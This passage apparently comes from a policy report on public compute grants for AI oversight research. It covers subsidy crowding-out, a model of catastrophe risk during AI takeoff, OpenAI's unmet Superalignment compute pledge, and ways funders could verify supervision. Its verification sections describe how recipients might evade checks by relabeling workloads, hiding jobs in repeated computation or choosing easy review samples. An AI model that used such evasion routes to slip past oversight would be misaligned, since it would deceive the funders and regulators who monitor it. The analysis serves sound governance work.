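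The size of the earmarked grant matters in both cases. A grant of 8 units would force the lab to use at least 8 for safety. Even if it moved all 5 of its own units to performance, the odds would rise by about 22 percent. To be sure of adding safety compute, a funder has to give more than the recipient would have spent on safety anyway. This is easiest with recipients that would have spent little or nothing, such as a university group that can't otherwise afford a judge model, and hardest with a large lab that already has a safety team.

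An unrestricted grant of 5 units, split 95 to 5 like the rest, would lower the odds by about 1 percent. An earmarked grant can therefore do worse than an unrestricted one if the lab responds by dropping its own safety work.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) looks at developers that sell access to their models rather than race for a single prize. Businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs when it misbehaves, so they pay more for a safer one, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. In the paper's economic model, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but require public money. Audits and fines also raise safety investment, without public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and so might slow adoption. Because customers already pay for some safety, part of a subsidy could replace safety spending that they would have funded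 anyway.

### Research subsidies in other industries

Economists have tested for decades whether companies add research subsidies to their own spending or use them to replace it, and the results are mixed. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed the evidence, and about a third of the studies it covered found that public money replaced private spending.

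The effect of a subsidy seems to depend heavily on the recipient's size and finances. In *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (2002), Lach found that subsidies led small Israeli manufacturers to spend much more of their own money on research, while large firms didn't increase their spending. Large firms received most of the subsidies, so the average effect was small. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell compared companies that ranked just above and just below the cutoff for US Energy Department grants. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, and the effects were stronger for companies that had more trouble raising money.

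Subsidies don't always lead small firms to spend more of their own money, however. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) found that companies in the American program that gives research grants to small businesses cut their own research spending by about a dollar for every dollar they received.

The pattern somewhat supports the UK's practice of letting small companies cover a larger share of a project with free compute than large ones. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because these studies measure a company's total research. A start-up could add every granted GPU-hour to its research, which would be counted as full additionality, and still move its own chips from checking models to training them. Moving chips between two kinds of research is easier than moving money out of research altogether, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

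### Whether customers or capability research should give up the chips

Without a grant, a lab that wants more safety compute has to take it from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from the chips that serve customers with taking it from the chips used to make models more capable.

The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At the start, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps that split, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with 25 percent.

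Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when a lab studies models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so raising safety compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator chooses the split of compute that minimizes the danger, while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying no capability by more than 12 months.

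Taking chips from customers immediately reduces their service but delays nothing. Taking chips from capability research slows progress at the frontier, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also means more months of exposure at each level of danger. Customers lose too, because better models arrive later. They may also wait longer for the research chips, which the lab frees up once it finishes the research.

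Gan compares the two at the point where a lab has already raised its safety share to about 15 percent by taking chips from customers:

| | From customers | From capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Delay per percentage point moved | None | About 3 days |
| Reduction in danger, relative to customers | 1 | 1.25 |
| Reduction in danger per unit of lost service, if freed research chips can serve customers at once | 0.084 | 0.062 |
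| Same, if freed research chips can't serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for oversight from customers causes less delay than taking it from capability research, but only if customers can use freed research chips immediately. This changes when customers would get 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. It also changes if more than 64 percent of compute initially goes to capability research. Each percentage point taken from research then causes less delay, so the compute for oversight should come from research regardless of whether customers can use the freed chips immediately.

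Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests that capability research may take more than 64 percent of the company's compute spending. According to Gan, at least 73 percent of that spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. The 73 percent includes free users and internal work, so the share for capability research could still be below the 64 percent threshold.

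When compute goes to safety matters as much as where it comes from. If customers can lose at most about two months' worth of service, using a constant 15 percent of compute for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Putting more than a third of compute into safety at the start and reducing the share later lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss of service. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead, and using chips for safety early takes less service from customers because compute is growing quickly. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same early emphasis on safety lowers it to 14 percent.

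These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Gan assumes the danger at each level of capability instead of estimating it, and measures customer services with an index that doesn't include prices. The model covers one lab and represents its rivals as a deadline. It assumes that the lab has no aims of its own, that the regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses every chip, and that installed compute grows at the same pace whatever the regulator decides. Gan also compares only a limited set of rules and doesn't rank subsidies against taxes or other policies. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and says he checked the output himself, but the paper is too recent to have had much outside scrutiny.

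The conclusion that safety spending should come early is probably more useful than the exact threshold. It is also a problem for public programs, because they take months to assess applications and years to build machines.

### What a public source would change

Gan's comparison leaves out compute from outside the lab. A public grant could in principle raise the safety share without rationing customers' compute or slowing research. To match an increase in that share from 5 to 15 percent, the government would have to supply about a tenth of the lab's own compute. For a company of Anthropic's size at the end of 2025, that is roughly 116,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the UK's whole target for 2030. If the lab's compute then doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the grant would have to reach about 930,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the 18 months.

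If governments rent chips from cloud companies whose machines are already full, other customers go without. This shifts the burden from the lab's customers to taxpayers and other users of compute, which may be fair, since everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe. A new public supercomputer increases the total supply of compute only if chipmakers can produce more chips to fill it.

The assumption that a regulator controls the lab's allocation matters even more with a grant. Suppose the government supplied safety compute equal to 5 percent of the lab's total, and the lab moved its own 5 percent to capability research. By Gan's formula for the pace of research, the takeoff period would end about two weeks early. The lab would have the same share of safety compute as before but less time to learn from it, so the danger would probably rise slightly. This agrees with the worst case of the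 earlier example, even though the two models represent safety very differently.

Gan mentions the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that a tax on GPUs might fund safety research. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, such a tax would help in two ways if θ is above α/β, because more expensive compute would raise safety and the revenue could buy earmarked compute. If θ is below α/β, the tax would lower safety, and the earmarked compute would have to offset that loss.

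Safety compute can also speed up capability research, even when a grant funds only oversight that would not have happened otherwise. Debate training in the Google DeepMind experiment, for example, also made the model slightly better at mathematics. Gan finds that not knowing whether safety work has such spillovers is a bigger problem for a regulator than not knowing how productive safety research is. Spillovers make grant recipients more willing to run the oversight, but also make it more likely that they would have paid for it without the grant.

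*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, a larger share of it goes to speed. Public programs usually try to increase the number of developers. This has its own benefits, but a program that brought new companies to the frontier could lead every lab in the race to spend less on safety.

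### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known private commitment of compute to safety in July 2023, when it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received that compute, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

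There was no agreed way to calculate the promised 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total at the end. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for more between budgets, managers routinely refused, even though it had never received close to 20 percent under any interpretation.

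Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then lost his influence after Altman returned. One said the problem had existed from the beginning. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work".

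A later estimate from a New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This estimate is less reliable than Kahn's reporting because the summary doesn't explain how the share was measured.

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, the promised compute would quickly have become a smaller share of the company's total. The promise covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and its total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. If "secured" meant compute already in use, the promised amount was only about 1 percent of what OpenAI was using by then. To keep pace with capability research, a pledge has to be a share of current compute.

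The team published its weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but Kahn's source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 the researchers who had left OpenAI included Collin Burns, who introduced the weak-to-strong method with colleagues.

A public grant to the team might have mostly added to its compute, since the team's managers were refusing to provide the chips themselves. But the managers could also have responded by cutting the compute the team already had. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known which had happened, because the company didn't publish how much compute the team used before or after the promise.

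More recent figures from Anthropic come closer to the baseline that a funder would need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out a way to report how the company divides its compute. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research done by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, though budgets include salaries as well as chips.

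The 6 percent could be too low because Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. The company also says some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. But the figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week, and Anthropic otherwise plans its compute as one pool rather than by workload. A company could raise its reported safety share by relabeling mixed work without changing how it uses its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and publish the totals by use, which would let a funder compare a recipient's own safety compute before and after a grant.

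## Conditions that could be attached, and how they could be checked

Public compute programs already attach conditions to their awards, mostly about openness and legal compliance. Three American systems outside the national programs have similar terms: ACCESS, whose *Acceptable Use Policy* covers university supercomputers that NSF funds; NERSC, an Energy Department computing center in California; and Empire AI, which serves a consortium of research institutions in New York State.

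| Program | What a recipient must do |
|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Report on progress and make research products openly available |
| ACCESS (US) | Use the machines only for the approved goals, in open research meant for publication |
| NERSC (US) | Produce no proprietary results or data |
| Empire AI (New York) | Let the program publish project details and reports |
| AIRR (UK) | Pay a set share of the project's costs, if the recipient is a company |
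| Large AI Grand Challenge (EU) | Release the model for non-commercial use or publish the findings |
| AI Gigafactories (EU, planned) | Comply with the AI Act and pass user screening |
| Independent AI Foundation Model Project (South Korea) | Develop the model in-house and survive elimination rounds |
| IndiaAI Mission (India) | Build the model in India on Indian data, with an open release in Sarvam's case |

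None of these conditions covers how a recipient supervises a model during training. American agencies seldom attach conditions on AI to any kind of grant. Bateyko and Levy, whose research is cited in Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026), analyzed more than 40,000 federal funding notices and read 407 that mentioned AI. They found that agencies promoted AI in the notices but rarely used grant terms to govern what happened afterwards. Davies and Vipra recommended that compute programs explore requirements for responsible practices and safety testing, with help from regulators and standards bodies, but acknowledged that specific mechanisms were underdeveloped.

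### What the machine's operator can observe

The operator of a machine is in the best position to check how recipients use it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they require banks to verify customers' identities and keep records. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and restrict those who break the rules. The proposal is aimed at commercial clouds and the largest training runs, but a public program could use the same methods more easily because it writes its own terms of access.

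| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Yes, for billing | The most compute a recipient could have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether a large job looks like training or inference |
| Activity inside each machine | Some operators collect it | The same, more precisely |
| Code, data and settings | No | Which model graded which answers |
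| Hours people spent checking | No | Whether anyone read the outputs |

A customer can hardly falsify billing records. It can disguise a job's power use and network traffic, but doing so would probably slow the job down.

Large-scale pretraining is fairly easy to recognize. It keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and moves data between them in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, using data from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a real data center has. They also warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake could get a customer reported. At that rate, an operator that classified one job from each of AIRR's 414 projects would mislabel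 about 21.

Supervision is harder to recognize because a judge model grading answers and a chatbot serving customers both use inference. An operator could see that a recipient had used 100,000 hours on inference without knowing whether the recipient was supervising a model or running a business.

Heim and colleagues also describe compute accounting, in which the operator estimates how many operations a customer used and compares the total with the jobs they declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of some jobs to confirm the declarations. The operator tries to account for so much of the chip time that too little remains for a violation. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and a dishonest user could hide other work among the repeated operations.

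Accounting for the compute used works better for ruling out a huge secret training run than for confirming careful supervision. If an operator accounted for 95 percent of a 1.4-million-hour grant, the remaining 70,000 hours would still be enough for nearly 300 runs of the DecomposeRL experiment with its large judge.

To confirm that a particular judge graded particular answers, somebody has to see the code and data, which commercial providers don't inspect without permission. Confidential computing, which runs a job in a protected part of the chip, may eventually let the customer prove a chosen fact about the job without revealing the rest. Nvidia's H100 already has the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for individual jobs, which could show, for example, that a model in use was subject to particular automated oversight. The software needs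 more work, and a receipt couldn't show how carefully a person had read an answer.

A public program could ask for the grading logs. A university group that has to publish its results anyway loses little by showing the logs to program staff, but a company would be more reluctant. NAIRR already has a working group that coordinates usage reporting, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*, and it could collect the logs along with compute hours. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists ensuring that public compute serves its stated purpose as an unsolved problem, partly because monitoring must also protect the privacy of users and of the people in their data.

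### Conditions on how recipients spend compute and money

A funder could earmark a pool of hours for oversight research. The NAIRR Pilot gives preference to projects in its focus areas and says others "may secondarily be considered". An earmarked pool would guarantee hours for oversight research even when other fields had stronger applications. A tenth of the UK's 8-million-hour open call would support six scaling studies on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

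Recipients would have to use their compute hours only for the approved project. The operator could count the hours and suspend an account, as ACCESS's terms allow, but it couldn't easily distinguish a debate experiment from other reinforcement learning. An applicant could appear to comply by describing ordinary work on accuracy as oversight research. Expert reviewers would be more likely than the operator to notice this. A large company could use every hour as promised while moving its own chips from safety to other work, so the pool is best suited to groups that have few chips of their own.

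Under a matching rule, the recipient would spend its own money on supervision in proportion to the compute it received. Matching a $2.8 million grant dollar for dollar would pay for about 47,000 hours of human checking at $60 an hour, nearly the whole audit in the hypothetical training run. This is the most direct way for a compute program to increase spending on wages. UK subsidy rules already require companies to contribute, though not specifically to supervision.

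The operator can't see the matching money, so the funder would need payroll records or invoices. Invoices from an outside labeling company are better evidence than a company's own estimate of how its engineers divide their time. A company that already spent $5 million a year on checking could submit those bills without spending any more. The funder could count only spending above the previous year's level, but a new company has no previous year to compare against, and an established one could postpone some checks to lower its baseline.

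A requirement to use a minimum share of training compute for supervision, such as 10 percent, would be easier to write into a contract, but it is probably the weakest design. The measured share depends heavily on what counts as supervision. For Apertus, grading took about 0.007 percent as much compute as pretraining. Also counting the compute used to generate the graded answers would nearly quadruple that figure without adding any supervision.

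A quota also discourages efficiency. The tiny judges in the DecomposeRL experiment cut a run's GPU-hours by four fifths with hardly any loss of accuracy, but a developer with a quota to fill would have a reason to keep the big judge. The developer could also collect 80 votes from a judge on each answer instead of eight. The operator would see roughly ten times as much inference but couldn't tell whether the extra votes improved anything.

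### Conditions on what recipients disclose

A funder could require recipients to train a model with a supervision method and again without it, then publish both results. The second run roughly doubles the compute for that stage, but a compute grant can cover this in full. A result showing no benefit would also be useful, because other teams could avoid paying for the same method.

The operator can confirm that two jobs of the declared size ran, but not that the comparison was fair. A recipient could appear to comply by using a badly tuned model as the baseline, or by running several comparisons and publishing the most favorable one. To make this harder, the funder could ask applicants to commit to a baseline, a test and a number of runs before they receive any hours. The operator could then re-run random segments and compare the results with the recipient's records. Re-running 1 percent of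 a 1.4-million-hour project would take 14,000 hours, which a program the size of AIRR could supply.

Outside evaluators could examine the model directly. Reuel and colleagues cite an argument that evaluators who can only send questions and read answers may reach misleading conclusions. To assess supervision, evaluators would also need the grader, a record of what it rewarded, and copies of the model from several points in training. They could work on the public machine, so the model's weights would not have to leave it. Reuel and colleagues suggest research on building this kind of access into secure computing clusters, including public ones.

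To check that evaluators had access to a model, the operator could log which files they opened. The recipient might still give them a more polished version than the one it planned to release, so the operator could also record a digital fingerprint of the final model file and check that it matches the file the evaluators received. The contract would have to specify how long evaluators can test and whether they can publish, because the recipient could otherwise allow only two days of testing or forbid publication. Some public machines are unsuitable for companies with sensitive data. Empire AI, for example, currently accepts only non-confidential data.

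### Conditions on timing and repayment

With staged release, a funder gives out part of the compute and releases the rest when the recipient shows that its supervision works. UKRI staged the release of hours on its Innovator route to test technical readiness, and South Korea's eliminations are a harsher version. An oversight program could release 1.4 million hours in four equal parts. Before each new part, people would grade a sample of outputs chosen by the funder, and the funder would compare their grades with those from the recipient's automated grader.

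The operator can easily enforce this condition. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible and mention milder measures, such as stopping one job or reducing the available compute. But the threat of losing compute weakens over time. The recipient has 1.05 million hours left to lose before the second stage, 350,000 before the last stage, and none after that. A funder should therefore do its most demanding review early. If the recipient chose the sample for review, it could pass by picking easy examples.

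Repayment would extend the threat beyond the last stage. The recipient would agree to refund the grant's value if it broke the terms. For a recipient that cares only about money, this works if:

chance of detection × repayment > savings from skipping supervision

Suppose the repayment is $2.8 million. A recipient that skipped the judge and critic tokens in the hypothetical run would save $600,000, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 21 percent to make skipping them unprofitable. A recipient that also skipped the human audit would save $3.6 million, which is more than the repayment, so it would profit even if detection were certain.

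The operator could detect some breaches, such as long periods of inference after training had finished. It would miss most careless checking, and a recipient could keep all the required records of audits in which nobody read closely. Repayment may also be impossible to collect from a start-up that has failed. It is most practical for clear breaches, such as refusing to let evaluators in or failing to publish a promised comparison.

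### What funders learn after an award

Funders can enforce these conditions only if they keep track of awards after making them. On September 19, 2026, Lavinda examined the public terms of 15 programs that give academics access to AI, and analyzed the ten that met her criteria, including NAIRR and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but seven reported no measure of use or results, and six didn't state how long access lasted.

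Between five and seven programs left it unclear who was liable for how people used the access. Lavinda gives a range because two AI-assisted readings of the documents disagreed. The analysis found nothing in NAIRR's terms about liability or duration, although Dahan's slides for applicants list a duration of 12 months. An applicant may therefore have to check several sources to find out what an award requires.

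Lavinda also tracked one award that she led at an American university. An AI company had given her team a workspace with 25 seats, and university policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She reports that she asked for approval to use the workspace with public data, received an automatic ticket, and still had no substantive reply 18 days later. A delay of that length would take up a fifth of a three-month Gateway award. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

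She proposes that programs record what share of awards is used, how long recipients take to start, whether their institution has cleared the work, whether the project is still active after a fixed period such as 90 days, and who is accountable for added users and restricted data. These measures would not show whether a team supervised a model well. But a program that already contacted recipients after 90 days could also ask how many outputs people had checked, at almost no extra cost.

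### When a developer would accept

A developer will agree to conditions only if:

value of the grant > added supervision + cost of delay + cost of disclosure

Added supervision is checking that the developer would not have done anyway. A grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour is worth $2.8 million. Suppose the funder requires the recipient to spend a tenth of those hours on judges and critics, and to have people audit the judges at the rate in the hypothetical run, one hour of auditing for every six GPU-hours of judging and critique. The judges and critics would use 140,000 GPU-hours, worth $280,000, that the recipient could have used for something else. The audit would take about 23,000 hours of people's time and cost $1.4 million. In the table, all of this is added supervision.

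| | University group | Start-up | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the grant | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Added supervision | $1.68 million | $1.68 million | $1.68 million |
| Delay | $0.04 million | $0.25 million | $9.6 million |
| Disclosure | None | $0.3 million | Not counted |
| Gain or loss | $1.08 million gain | $0.57 million gain | At least $8.5 million loss |

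The costs of delay and disclosure are assumptions. The university group loses a month's work from five people who cost $8,000 a month each. It plans to publish anyway, so disclosure costs it nothing. The start-up loses a month at $250,000 and some of its advantage over competitors. The frontier lab has a compute budget of about $50 billion a year, like OpenAI's, and the conditions leave 1 percent of its chips idle for a week.

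The university group would have a net gain but might still have to refuse, because it can't pay auditors in GPU-hours. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have funding for the research. The group would need either $1.4 million in cash from elsewhere or a condition that required less human labor. A group that studies oversight is better placed, because it may already have planned and funded some of the checking and would only have to pay for the rest.

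The start-up would accept if it would otherwise have rented the chips. If not, the hours are worth less to it than $2.8 million. It would also lose money by accepting if the conditions delayed it by more than about three months, so a slow review could deter more participants than a strict one.

The frontier lab spends $2.8 million on compute about every half hour, so no realistic version of this grant would interest it. It would accept only if it already did the required checking and the terms caused almost no delay, and then the grant would not increase supervision.

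Start-ups and universities can face the same problem, because the recipients most willing to accept are often those that need to change least. The condition also limits what a funder can buy. A recipient that cares only about money won't add more than $2.8 million of supervision in return for this grant, however well the funder writes and checks the contract.

### Executive Order 14141

The US government briefly planned to attach safety and security terms to leases of federal land for AI data centers, which would be more valuable to a frontier lab than a small compute grant. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each identify, if possible, at least three federal sites that companies could lease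 for data centers capable of training leading AI models. The companies would pay all the costs, including the market value of the land, and could apply for the federal permits they needed.

Where the two departments judged it consistent with national defense and the public interest, leases or contracts would require companies to:

- follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that covered model weights
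- sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, on joint research and evaluation of models developed, run or stored at the site
- report their investors, and exclude any that the departments considered a security risk
- cooperate in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security
- plan to rent compute not dedicated to frontier training to start-ups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms

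The agreement with the institute is a close precedent for making outside evaluation a condition of public support. The evaluators would have assessed the risks of the models rather than how well training was supervised. Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned for the site, and their safety and security measures were one of 16 selection criteria. Companies might have accepted these terms because opening a large data center a few months early can be worth far more than $2.8 million.

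President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for announcing the winning companies. The White House objected to its "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" (*President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The order had required companies to obtain new clean power for the sites and to submit plans on labor standards. The revocation also ended the order's security and evaluation terms.

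The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, such as loans, grants, tax incentives and off-take contracts, for large data center projects. It set no AI safety terms for the companies that receive the support, so the government was offering more money with fewer conditions than before. A funder that wants its oversight conditions to last should keep them separate from more contested goals and put them in signed contracts, which are harder to undo than an executive order.

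### The case against conditions

Conditions may drive applicants away, and Davies and Vipra warn that overly restrictive ones could deter valuable research. Programs with more applicants than compute, such as AIRR, can tolerate losing some. But a careful company might leave because it refuses to disclose valuable grading data, while a weaker company with nothing to protect would accept the condition. Letting evaluators examine the data on the public machine, without publishing it, would keep more of the careful companies.

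Paperwork is a bigger burden for small teams, because a professor without administrative staff would have to write both the supervision plan and the reports that followed. A ten-page plan would also undo much of the simplicity of NAIRR's three-page application.

Funders could scale the conditions to the size of the award, as Heim and Anderljung suggested for NAIRR. A 10,000-hour project would answer a few questions about its graders, while a million-hour project would accept re-runs and outside evaluation. The thresholds would need regular revision, because Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to reduce the hardware cost of reaching a given level of AI capability. A project of the same size could therefore produce more capable models each year.

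The most serious objection is that a government that can require supervision can also use grant conditions to steer research toward conclusions it likes. Its aims can also change quickly, as they did when safety dropped off NAIRR's list of research priorities. An earmarked pool is especially vulnerable to this because officials choose its topic. However, a program that favors fusion and biology also steers research, so removing the oversight pool wouldn't make the program neutral.

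Davies and Vipra propose independent advisory bodies, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, to allocate compute by published criteria. Such a body could also decide whether a recipient had broken the conditions attached to its compute, so that a minister couldn't withdraw compute from a team because its findings were unwelcome. The conditions can be narrow. For example, a program could require a team to publish how it checked its model and how often the checks failed, without dictating what the team studies or concludes.
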